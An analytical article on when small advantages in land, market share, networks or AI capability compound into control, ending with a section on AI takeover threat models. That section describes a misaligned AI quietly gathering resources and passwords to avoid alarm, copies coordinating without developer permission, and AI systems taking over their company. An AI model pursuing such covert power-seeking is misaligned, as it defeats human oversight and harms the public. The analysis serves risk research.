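# Compounding and Diminishing Returns to Small Strategic Advantages

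## What it means for an advantage to compound or level off

An incremental advantage is a gain in resources, access or influence too small to decide a rivalry by itself. For example, a state moves a border fence slightly into its neighbour's land, a firm takes another point of market share, or an AI system with aims its developers never intended obtains the password to one more server. None of these is worth fighting over, because resisting would hurt the other side more than the loss does. People in several fields have asked whether a long series of such gains adds up to control, or levels off because others resist and each further gain is harder to get.

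Balance-of-power theorists treat the question as a problem about territory. In *The Art of Commitment*, the strategist Thomas Schelling observed that "Many territories are just not worth a war", which gives an aggressor the chance to take them one at a time. *Salami Tactics* (2021) describes this method as a series of faits accomplis, in which the aggressor acts without asking and keeps each change small enough that reversing it would be worse for the rival than accepting it. It cites Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War states have gained territory by fait accompli roughly nine times as often as by coercive threat.

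Economists who study concentrated markets face a similar problem with market share. The political scientist James Fearon wrote mainly about states in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), but he drew the parallel with firms: if a larger market share helps a firm in a price war, then each concession its competitors make to avoid one puts them in a weaker position for the next. Cyber strategists disagree about whether constant low-level intrusion settles into a balance or becomes self-reinforcing. Writers on AI risk ask whether a country, a company or a misaligned system could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for complete world domination, without ever making a move large enough to alarm anyone.

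### Holdings, share and control

"Compound" can apply to three quantities that are easy to confuse. An actor's holdings are whatever it owns or can use, such as land, revenue, computers, or stolen passwords. Its share is its holdings relative to its rivals'. Its control is what it can get done against their opposition.

Suppose one actor starts with 60 units and its rival with 40, and both grow by 10 per cent a year. After ten years they hold about 156 and 104. Both holdings have compounded and the gap has widened from 20 units to 52, but the larger actor still has 60 per cent of the total. If the larger actor grows by 12 per cent a year while its rival grows by 10, its share rises to 64 per cent over the decade. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives a similar example of equal growth: if American output is eight times British output and both grow at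 the same exponential rate, the ratio stays at eight.

In a rivalry, an advantage has compounding returns when each gain makes the next one larger or easier, so that the lead over rivals grows as a ratio as well as in absolute size. Steady growth alone is not enough for this. An advantage has diminishing returns when each further gain is smaller or harder to get than the one before.

The rate at which a larger share of resources turns into control can vary. In Fearon's model, two states divide a territory each period. One demands a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The odds of winning come from a contest function, a formula that converts the two sides' resources, here the land each held beforehand, into their chances of victory. If the territory is finely divisible and the odds change without jumps, no war occurs. The demanding state asks for the most its rival would give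 up rather than fight, then does the same from the new division. The outcome depends on how strongly the odds respond to land. If a little extra territory shifts them a lot, the state that starts out weaker loses everything, or nearly everything, through a series of concessions, none of which was worth a war. If they respond weakly, almost any starting point leads to a stable division.

A large lead in resources may also fail to produce the expected advantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the idea that countries should drop AI rules to stay ahead, reports that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion, but did not open a durable gap in capability. The comparison dates from mid-2025 and covers how well the models perform, not what the extra hardware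 earns once businesses use it.

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) focuses on earnings. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as an economic lead that reinforces itself until a rival can no longer restore balance, and distinguishes this capacity for dominance from the political intent to use it.

### A rule for growth

One short equation covers many of the ways in which holdings can feed on themselves:

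dA/dt = rA^e

Here A is what the actor holds, dA/dt is the speed at which A grows, and r is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent e is an elasticity, the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by one per cent. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) applies the same rule to AI systems that help to build their successors, with k in place of r and r in place of e.

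If A starts at 1, r = 0.1 and time is in years, the solution for e = 0.5 is (1 + 0.05t)². For e = 1 it is exponential growth at 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously. For e = 1.5 it is 1/(1 − 0.05t)², and the denominator reaches zero after 20 years.

| Years | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
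| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

After ten years the columns are still within a factor of two of each other. Ord treats the infinite value as a sign that the equation must stop describing the process before that value is reached. He also shows that if each cycle of the feedback loop takes some minimum time, growth can still outpace every exponential but cannot become infinite.

The exponent also determines whether a relative lead grows or shrinks. Dividing the rule by A gives the percentage growth rate, rA^(e−1), which rises with size when e is above 1 and falls with size when e is below 1. Suppose a leader starts with A = 2 and a rival with A = 1, and each grows on its own. After ten years the leader's two-to-one advantage has shrunk to about 1.6 to one if e = 0.5, is unchanged if e = 1, and has grown to 5.8 to one if e = 1.5. When e = 0.5, the leader still gains more each year than its rival,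 and the absolute gap grows from 1 unit to 1.4. Someone who looked only at that gap would think the leader was pulling away, even though its share of the total was falling.

All this assumes that the advantage can be measured. Land is measured in square kilometres and revenue in dollars, but influence has no agreed unit, and neither does the capability of an AI system. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because the rating is in effect a logarithm of those odds. The same history can therefore show diminishing returns on one scale and increasing returns on another, so an estimate of e means little unless its author says what A measures.

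### Ceilings and thresholds

Exponential growth usually runs into a limit. The logistic, the standard S-shaped curve, subtracts a term from the exponential rule to account for this: dA/dt = rA − rA²/K, where A is current holdings, r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. While A is small, the subtracted term has little effect and growth speeds up. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling, and after that each year adds less than the one before. With r = 0.1, a start of 1 and a ceiling of 10, holdings reach 2.3 after ten years, 4.5 after twenty and 8.6 after forty.

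The ten-year figure falls between the 2.25 and the 2.72 in the table, so a record of the first decade with ordinary measurement error could fit any of those curves. Ord concludes that once the simple power rule is only one possibility among several, returns over a finite period cannot show whether a process will explode. Easy early gains are therefore weak evidence that the gains will continue.

An advantage may also level off late. An actor whose gains level off only once it holds a thousand times as much as its rivals has still won. Sytsma remarks that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, the gap in the RAND model would settle at a very large but finite size instead of growing without bound. This might make little practical difference to the follower.

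Where there is a threshold, leads below it shrink and leads above it grow. Diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology or methods to its rivals, can help create one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, models diffusion as closing a fixed fraction of the gap per unit of time, so diffusion slows as the gap narrows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that diffusion removes a tenth of a lead each year, while a lead of G points adds 0.01G² points. A lead of 5 points then loses 0.5 and gains 0.25 in a year, so it shrinks. A lead of 20 loses 2 and gains 4, and grows faster the next year. The threshold is 10 points, where gains equal losses. Leads of 9 and 11 points would look similar at first, even though the first is shrinking and the second is growing.

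Writers use different thresholds for when an advantage compounds. Forethought's is a share of the world economy. If growth became faster than exponential, a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest by itself, because the other three quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc would need more than half, which the United States and its allies together already have. Sytsma's threshold is the strength of the feedback rather than the size of the lead. Even a modest head start grows into dominance if the feedback is strong enough, but it fades if the feedback is weak.

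### Three views and four disputed points

These curves match three views of incremental advantage. Those who expect gains to compound think e is above 1, or that control rises steeply with share, so a patient actor can turn a small lead into dominance without a decisive battle. Others expect gains to saturate. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, summarise a classic version by Robert Gilpin, a theorist of international relations, in which rivalry reaches equilibrium when neither side can gain more than it spends by pressing for further change, because projecting power costs more farther from home. On the threshold view, each camp is right about one side of a tipping point, and the disagreement is about where that point lies.

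Much of the disagreement comes down to four points of fact. One is whether rivals combine in time. Balancing means building up one's own strength or allying with others to check a growing power, and bandwagoning means siding with the stronger or rising power. Each gain is harder to make than the last when rivals balance, and easier when they bandwagon. In the *Salami Tactics* model, a rival gives way when it expects to lose more by retaliating than it would save in present and future influence. Much therefore depends on how early the rival comes to believe that more gains will follow, which happens sooner when the gains are frequent or brazen.

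Covert gains provoke no such response while they stay hidden, and scholars dispute whether the intruder keeps them or the defender eventually finds and undoes them. Cyber persistence theory, which holds that states must continuously contest one another's networks, predicts that this will produce tacit limits and some stability. Healey and Snyder doubt it. They compare a stable system to a thermostat, which corrects any disturbance, and think cyber rivalry is closer to a spiral. Eight years after the United States adopted the approach, they see no obvious reduction in its adversaries' malicious activity. This is evidence against a settled balance, but it is not evidence that any one side's gains are accumulating.

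How long a lead lasts, in markets and in AI development, depends largely on diffusion. The post that accompanies Sytsma's report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, notes that Britain's machinery monopoly and America's dominance in semiconductors both eroded, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 seemed to confirm the pattern for AI in January 2025. The post adds that rivals' best models can converge in capability without their economic outcomes converging. Forethought's analysis treats diffusion as the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest, and tentatively concludes that a leader would need a concerted effort to prevent diffusion.

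The remaining dispute is about the size of e when AI systems speed up AI research. Better systems can do more of the research and so bring the next improvement sooner, but each idea can be found only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that developers have already used up. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add a financial loop, in which higher output pays for further research, and find that growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns. It is unsettled whether they do. In a July 2026 note for METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI, two researchers listed shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. They did not find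 overwhelming evidence for any of these, and said they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

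## How reinvestment, networks and position can make small gains grow

The argument that small gains compound comes mostly from economics. Economists and political scientists have described several mechanisms that could cause this compounding, each of which depends on different conditions and stops at a different point.

### Reinvestment

A firm that makes a profit can spend it on more machines, which bring in more profit. Its capital growth depends on the return it earns and how much of it the firm reinvests. Suppose one firm has $60 million of capital and its rival has $40 million. If both earn 12 per cent a year and reinvest half of it, both grow by 6 per cent and their shares of the combined capital don't change. If the larger firm reinvests three-quarters instead, it grows by 9 per cent a year and holds about 72 per cent of the combined capital after twenty years. It would reach the same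 share by reinvesting half and earning 18 per cent.

To widen its lead, the leader therefore has to earn a higher return than its rival or reinvest a larger share of its return. The same condition applies to states, which can reinvest when conquered land yields more than it costs to hold.

A firm usually takes its best opportunities first, so its return falls as it grows. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, expect larger actors to earn higher returns on information. Because anyone can copy information at almost no cost, competition pushes its price towards zero, and small producers earn little from creating it. A company with enough capital can still profit, for instance by keeping some information private and manufacturing inventions based on it. They think AI will widen this difference by making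 it easier to extract value from public information. They see "no natural limit" to the resulting concentration, and call the extreme case, in which very few actors or even one hold most of the power, a "capital singularity".

Vincent and his co-authors offer no model or estimate of how the return changes with size, so the claim that there is no limit is a conjecture. They also think journalists, researchers and other producers could prevent this outcome by bargaining collectively over the use of their work. AI companies would then have to pay for it, and more of the value would stay with the producers.

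### Increasing returns and lock-in

Some technologies improve as more people use them, because users gain experience and engineers draw on that experience to build better versions. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied competition between two such technologies in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and in the article that grew out of it, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Alfred Marshall had already noticed that one firm eventually prevails in an industry where firms' costs fall as they grow, but he could say only that the winner would be whichever "first gets a good start". Arthur wanted to describe how that good start arises.

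In his model, people arrive one at a time and permanently choose technology A or B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each person's payoff is a fixed amount for the technology itself plus an amount for each earlier adopter of that technology. Suppose the fixed amount is 10 for the technology a person prefers and 5.5 for the other, and each earlier adopter adds 1.

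While neither technology is far ahead, everyone picks their natural favourite, so each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Once A is five adopters ahead, even a person who naturally prefers B would get 0.5 more from A, so they choose A too. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow. The same happens in reverse if B gets five ahead.

With these numbers, the market locks in after 25 arrivals on average. A's chance of winning starts at 50 per cent, rises to 60 per cent if the first person happens to prefer A, and reaches 80 per cent when A is three ahead. Someone who knew all the payoffs but not the order of arrival therefore couldn't predict the winner. Arthur points out that the winner may be the worse technology in the long run, since each person considers only the versions available on the day they choose.

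If each adopter instead reduced the payoff by 1, for example by bidding up the price of a scarce input, people who prefer A would switch to B once A was five ahead. The lead could never exceed five, and each technology's share would settle at a half.

In the simple version of the model, the next person is equally likely to choose either technology even when A is four ahead, so a small lead doesn't make the next gain any easier. It only brings A closer to the point at which everyone switches. Arthur also considers a population in which everyone's preferences differ. There the switch is gradual, and each addition to the lead makes the next person somewhat more likely to choose A, which is closer to compounding in the sense defined earlier.

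The subsidy needed to counter a lead grows quickly as adoption continues. When A first gets five ahead, a subsidy of 1 for choosing B would win back the people who naturally prefer B. A hundred adopters later, the subsidy would have to be more than 100. Arthur concludes that small taxes and subsidies can't reverse a lock-in, while a subsidy large enough to do so may drive out the dominant technology instead of restoring a balance.

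Arthur gives several historical examples. Christopher Sholes arranged the QWERTY keyboard in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming, and employers, typists and teachers then adopted it in turn. Petrol cars pulled ahead of steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better and manufacturers such as Ransom Olds moved into petrol. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study which found that a steam engine could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. It is still hard to know how good steam cars would have become, because hardly anyone kept developing them. Both histories fit Arthur's model, but the car example would also fit if petrol had been bound to win.

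Arthur expects lock-in only while returns keep rising. If the benefits of experience run out, two competing technologies can share the market. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as engineers use up the good dam sites, so it doesn't drive out other sources of electricity. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, coexisted until the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton. Arthur also assumes that nobody owns either technology or sets its price. His model therefore doesn't allow a rival state or firm that sees itself falling behind to cut prices or pay people to switch before the market tips.

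### How much a larger network is worth

Other people's choices can also affect a product's value directly. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, credits the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro with the idea of network externalities, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as the number of users grows. For example, a track gauge is more useful to a railway if more of its connecting railways use the same gauge. This gives new customers a reason to choose the larger network, which then grows further.

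The strength of that reason depends on how a network's value grows with its size. Bob Metcalfe, who founded the networking company 3Com, proposed the best-known rule around 1980. In a network of n members, each can connect to n − 1 others, so the number of possible connections is roughly proportional to n². If all connections are equally valuable, the network's value is also roughly proportional to n².

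Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly (2006) object in *Metcalfe's Law is Wrong* that connections aren't equally valuable, since most people communicate often with a few others and never with the rest. They assume that a member's second most valuable connection is worth half as much as the best one, the third a third as much, and so on. In a network of n members, the value to each member is then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows roughly like the logarithm of n, so the whole network is worth about n log n.

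For networks of 60 and 40 million users, the two rules give quite different results:

| | n² | n log n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total value, larger network relative to smaller | 2.25 | 1.53 |
| Value per member, larger relative to smaller | 1.5 | 1.02 |
| Increase in total value if the two connect | 92% | 4% |
| Smaller network's gain from connecting, relative to the larger's | 1 | 1.2 |

Value per member matters most for compounding, because new customers compare networks on it. Under n², the larger network is 50 per cent more useful to join. Under n log n, it is only about 2 per cent more useful, so a slightly better product or lower price could outweigh the difference, and the larger network's lead might take a very long time to grow.

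Briscoe and his co-authors also used the history of telecommunications as evidence. Under n², two networks gain equally from connecting, whatever their sizes, so large networks should be willing to connect to small ones. In practice they have often refused, which makes more sense under n log n, where the smaller network gains more. Van Hove (2014) argues that this inference is flawed. Under either rule, a large network might refuse because it hopes to attract the smaller one's customers by leaving them isolated. Van Hove leaves open which rule is more realistic, treating it as an empirical question.

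The evidence on that question is mixed. *Metcalfe's Law*, a commentary on the website Gwern.net, cites data from Facebook and the Chinese company Tencent, which became much more valuable as they grew, roughly as Metcalfe's rule predicts. But such companies also improve their services over time, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from having more users.

Metcalfe (2006), in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*, stood by his rule that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users (n²), but conceded that he had never tested it numerically. He thought it applied mostly to smaller networks approaching "critical mass", the size at which the benefits begin to exceed the costs. If a connection costs C and each link to another user is worth A, critical mass is C/A users. 3Com's first network card cost $5,000 in 1980, so if each link was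 worth $100 (an invented figure), critical mass was 50 users. By 1982 the card cost $1,000, and critical mass had fallen to 10. Metcalfe also suggested that in very large networks the value of each link might fall by enough to outweigh the growth in the number of links.

Adding users doesn't always make a network much more useful. *Confronting the Limits of Networks*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the examples of an American's telephone, which wouldn't become much more useful if everyone in China and India suddenly had one, and of people who send junk email, who make a network worse for everybody else. Compatibility can also remove the leader's advantage, because customers of a smaller network who can reach everyone on the larger one have no reason to switch. Yoo (2015) reports in *Moore's Law, Metcalfe's Law, and Optimal Interoperability* that commentators have used Metcalfe's law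 to argue that regulators should require networks to connect.

### Control of a hub

Networks can also give power to a state that doesn't own them. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that global networks for finance and information have grown unevenly, with a few hubs that nearly everyone depends on. This gives an advantage to states with legal authority over the hubs. That advantage is an example of positional leverage, which is influence that comes from an actor's place in a network, beyond the resources it owns.

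Farrell and Newman attribute the hubs partly to preferential attachment, the tendency of newcomers to connect to whatever is already best connected. Private companies also centralise their dealings to keep them manageable. A bank that wants to send money abroad, for example, would rather join one widely used system than make separate arrangements with thousands of other banks. A government can gain power from this even if nobody involved intended it.

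Preferential attachment doesn't necessarily increase the leader's share, although people often describe it as the rich getting richer. If newcomers choose between two hubs in proportion to each hub's existing connections, a hub with 60 per cent of the connections gets about 60 per cent of the new ones. Its share grows only if newcomers favour the larger hub more strongly than that.

A state with authority over a hub can gather information from the traffic passing through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or cut an adversary off from it, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. In a talk summarised by the research firm NSI, Newman said that SWIFT records almost 30 million transactions a day, and that the US government has used it to fight terrorism and impose sanctions on Iran.

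The power also extends to foreign companies. After the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, it restored penalties, many of which applied to foreign firms, including some with no presence in the United States. European allies protested, but their companies found the sanctions hard to ignore because the American financial system was so important.

A state's position in a network helps it gain further advantages because information from a hub can show it where others are vulnerable. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage within "a contained system". The advantage lasts only while others can't easily leave that system. Farrell and Newman warn about overuse and consider how targeted states might respond. Each time a government cuts someone off, it gives other countries a reason to build an alternative,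 and if enough of them move, the hub becomes less useful to those who remain. Surveillance gives them less reason to do so while it stays secret. A hub can therefore give a state a lot of influence for many years without that influence growing each time the state uses it.

### Whether the leader or the follower tries harder

Even if a lead makes the next gain easier, the leader might become complacent, or the follower might give up. Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, modelled this and reviewed earlier models, borrowing two terms from the economist John Vickers. Under "increasing dominance", the leader tries harder and tends to stay ahead. Under "action-reaction", the follower tries harder and the lead tends to alternate.

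In one model of competition for patents, by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery (1982), a monopolist faces a rival that might patent a substitute for its product. Suppose the monopolist earns 100 alone, and each firm would earn 35 if they shared the market. If the rival got the patent, it would gain 35 but the monopolist would lose 65, so the monopolist spends more on research and gets the patent first, even if it never uses it.

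Jennifer Reinganum (1985) reached the opposite conclusion. In her model, the time until the next discovery depends on how much the firms spend on research. Suppose the incumbent earns 60 from the existing technology, and the new one would earn 100 for whoever discovers it. A rival would gain the full 100, but the incumbent would gain only 40, because the new technology replaces its old income. The incumbent therefore spends less on research and is more likely to lose its position. Its past success also gives it no head start on the next discovery.

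In Vickers's model, a firm's lead can either grow or pass back and forth between rivals. Two firms bid for a series of technologies, each of which lowers costs further. If the firm with higher costs earns nothing, the leader keeps winning and its dominance increases. If the industry earns more when the follower catches up, the follower wins the next bid and the lead alternates.

Rasmusen's explanation for increasing dominance depends on how much effort future competition would take. In each period, two players decide how much effort to make, and each can be ahead, level or behind. Both try hardest when they are level, because either could then move ahead or fall behind. Suppose that being ahead is worth 10 more than being level, that being level is worth 10 more than being behind, and that the extra effort of competing on level terms lowers each player's payoff by 2 in the next period. A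 leader that holds on keeps the 10 and avoids losing the 2, so it has 12 at stake. A follower that catches up gains 10 but loses 2, so it has only 8 at stake. The leader therefore makes more effort.

In the last period there is no future competition to avoid, and both players make the same effort. Rasmusen proves the result for a two-period game. He also claims it for longer games, but he acknowledges in the appendix that a crucial step in that proof is flawed, and he abandoned the draft. Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro (1987) also found that the leader spends more, but in their model this is because the firms are racing towards a single discovery and the leader is closer to it.

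These results are about how long a lead lasts more than how large it becomes. In Rasmusen's model a player can't be more than one step ahead, and the follower always has some chance of drawing level. The model also assumes that effort is equally effective in attack and defence. If effort did nothing to protect a lead, the leader would have no reason to exert any.

Rasmusen suggests that the model could apply to arms races, in which the leading country would spend more to avoid a more expensive contest later. He adds that this holds only while more weapons bring more power. If extra warheads add no power beyond a certain number, the leader has no reason to build more, and a follower that keeps building can catch up.

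## The argument that AI could reach control by accumulating small gains

Firms and states grow by building factories, hiring people or attracting users. An AI system could also grow by running more copies of itself. Several writers on AI risk think this would let the system, or whoever directs it, reach control through gains too small to be worth fighting over. They rely on three premises: resources help with almost any goal, an AI system can turn resources into more AI, and an actor that keeps growing faster than everyone else eventually outweighs them.

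### Resources as a means to almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an advanced system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and keep itself running, because both make the goal easier to reach. Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals tend to share some intermediate ones. More computers would help both a system that aims to prove theorems and one that aims to raise a company's profits. In a 2022 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the argument to systems that make plans and understand how having power would affect those plans.

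Not every system would necessarily gather resources. A system that has to book one flight gains little from a second data centre. A system that expects its developers to notice a stolen password and retrain it could lose more than it gains by stealing one. The premise that a system would gather resources is most plausible for one that pursues an open-ended goal over a long period. Such a system also has a reason to prefer small gains, since each one is less likely to alarm anybody.

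### Copying as a form of reinvestment

A human expert takes years to train, and nobody can duplicate one. As Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment*, anyone with a trained AI system can copy it for the cost of the computing power.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hardware to run one copy of an AI costs $40,000 and that the copy earns $20,000 a year after electricity costs. If all the earnings go on more hardware, the number of copies grows by 50 per cent a year and doubles about every 20 months. If customers pay less as more copies compete for the same work, and each copy earns only $10,000, growth falls to 25 per cent and doubling takes just over three years. But if the copies improve their own software and halve the hardware each one needs, the growth rate doubles, back to 50 per cent. Growth therefore speeds up or slows down depending on whether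 better software outweighs falling earnings.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that match human experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems. They estimate that a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. The paper's 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

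Copies of one system might also cooperate more easily than people do. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies each running a million copies of its one to three smartest systems, so that about ten minds would "get to decide almost everything". The scenario assumes that copies keep the same aims and act on them together. Agents can coordinate without their developers' permission, as some of OpenAI's did in a 2026 hacking incident, but the claim that millions of copies would stay united for years is much stronger.

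### How fast a leader outweighs the rest

Suppose a leading economy produces 25 per cent of world output and grows by 30 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. The leader starts with one unit of output for every three elsewhere, and that ratio rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. The leader reaches half of world output when the ratio has tripled, after about 4.7 years, and 90 per cent when it has grown 27-fold, after about 14 years.

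The result is very sensitive to the growth rate. A RAND simulation of 2025 to 2045 suggests that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster a year. If the leader grew by 6.8 per cent a year and the others by 3, it would need about 30 years to reach half of world output and about 91 years to reach 90 per cent. Other countries would have decades to copy its methods or ally against it.

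### Kokotajlo's case for a decisive strategic advantage

The end point is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a capability that an actor can have without ever using. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pictured a single project whose AI improved itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Critics replied that sudden jumps in technology are rare, and that one project was unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

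Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture but argued that it still left at least a 30 per cent chance that one project could gain such an advantage. He noted that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress became 10 times faster, a lead of 3 years should therefore be enough, and if it became 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years.

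Kokotajlo then used a simple model to show how a project could get that far ahead. Each project discovers innovations and either publishes them or keeps them secret. The leader can use its own secrets as well as everything public, so it can have more innovations than any rival even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. Its extra knowledge also helps it discover more. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, and noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build a bomb. He also thought investors or governments could support a secretive project for several years.

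England tried and failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo argued that an AI project would leak much less than a whole economy. He doubted that rivals would easily form a coalition to share research, because he thought AI progress depended heavily on a few talented people talking face to face.

Kokotajlo later withdrew this reasoning in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader gets further ahead in ideas, but the follower stays the same number of years behind. He compares them to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

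If most ideas are public, the lead in time shrinks. Suppose a leader is 30 ideas ahead of a follower that gains 10 ideas a year, so the follower is three years behind. Research then becomes ten times faster. The leader gains 100 ideas a year, of which 90 are public and 10 are secret. After a year the leader is 40 ideas ahead, but the follower gains 90 a year and would need only about five months to reach the leader's current position. Under Kokotajlo's original assumption, the leader needs the equivalent of 30 years of progress at the old pace, or 300 ideas.

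Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a period of rapid progress would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. He still thought a short lead could be decisive if it came at the right moment. He guessed that a single company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of such a period would probably have a large enough advantage. He also put more weight on small organisations taking control of larger ones. A company's AI systems might take control of the company, which might then gain control of a government through lobbying and activism aided by AI.

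The same confusion is possible in the "dominance doctrine" that Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Its supporters expect that once AI systems do most AI research, progress will compound exponentially and any gap will grow, making even a small lead insurmountable. But as noted earlier, equal exponential growth leaves the ratio unchanged. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio grows even though the delay stays the same. With e = 1.5, as in the table in the first section, a project one year behind is at a disadvantage of about 1.2 to one after ten years and 4 to one after nineteen. The leader would have to use that advantage before growth slowed, and supporters expect it to do so by disabling its rivals' weapons and AI programmes.

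### Outgrowing the world through trade and investment

Tom Davidson of Forethought proposed that a country could gain control through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can spend its output on more AI labour, which produces more output. Davidson thinks this loop could make growth faster than exponential, so that a leader above the half-of-output threshold described earlier could outgrow everyone else.

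The United States has about a quarter of world output. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many places. But if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would still have more than half of what remained. It could threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate terms that preserved its lead, or withdraw from trade gradually.

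Davidson is less confident about diffusion. AI labour is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the leading country. American companies might compete to have their systems guide workers in German factories, which would then build the first generation of robots. Those robots would build the next generation, also in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that American companies wanted to make. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) instead describes a policy of gaining global dominance through technology exports.

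One reader who replied to Forethought's essay is less worried about leaks, because people copy and spy at a human pace while AI would speed up everything else. The reader thinks even a small nation could outgrow the world if it began accelerating years, or perhaps only months, ahead of others and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

Outgrowing others could also set a precedent. If 51 out of 100 equally rich people formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson finds this argument unconvincing when a shared ideology holds the bloc together, or when the bloc is a single country whose government can prevent a split.

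Even if one country outgrew the others, they would catch up once it reached the limits of technology. Davidson suggests that it could make its lead permanent by taking resources nobody yet owns, especially the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the earth.

A single company would have a harder task. It would need to gain a monopoly on the best AI and then, before the monopoly ended, accumulate more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has $400 trillion. Starting with $1 trillion, it would have to double its capital every month for nine months. Davidson estimated that capital would initially double about once a year. He later wrote that faster doubling was more plausible if AI software had already improved dramatically by then.

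### Whether others can copy a power-seeker

Every route so far depends on an advantage that others can't obtain. In some symmetrical games, the second player provably has no guaranteed way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any harmless opening move and then use the same method. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies a similar idea to AI. Suppose a misaligned system controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. If the system can gain influence by investing, building copies of itself or settling new territory, people with AI that shares their aims can use the same methods. The system should then end up with about 1 per cent of the influence over the future.

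Christiano also considered how this could fail. AI that reliably does what people want may be less capable than AI that doesn't. People need food and air and have to survive a conflict, whereas a machine may not. A system might also manipulate people into changing what they want. The assumption is about what people could do, so it gives little protection if they don't notice they have a rival.

The analogy with games also requires that one side's gain is always the other's loss. The forum comment *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* describes a game in which this is not true. Player A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning and otherwise makes both players lose. If A passes, B has the same choices, and if B passes too, each has an even chance of winning. Both players value their own victory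 at 3 and a joint loss at 0. B also values A's victory at 0, but A values B's victory at 2.

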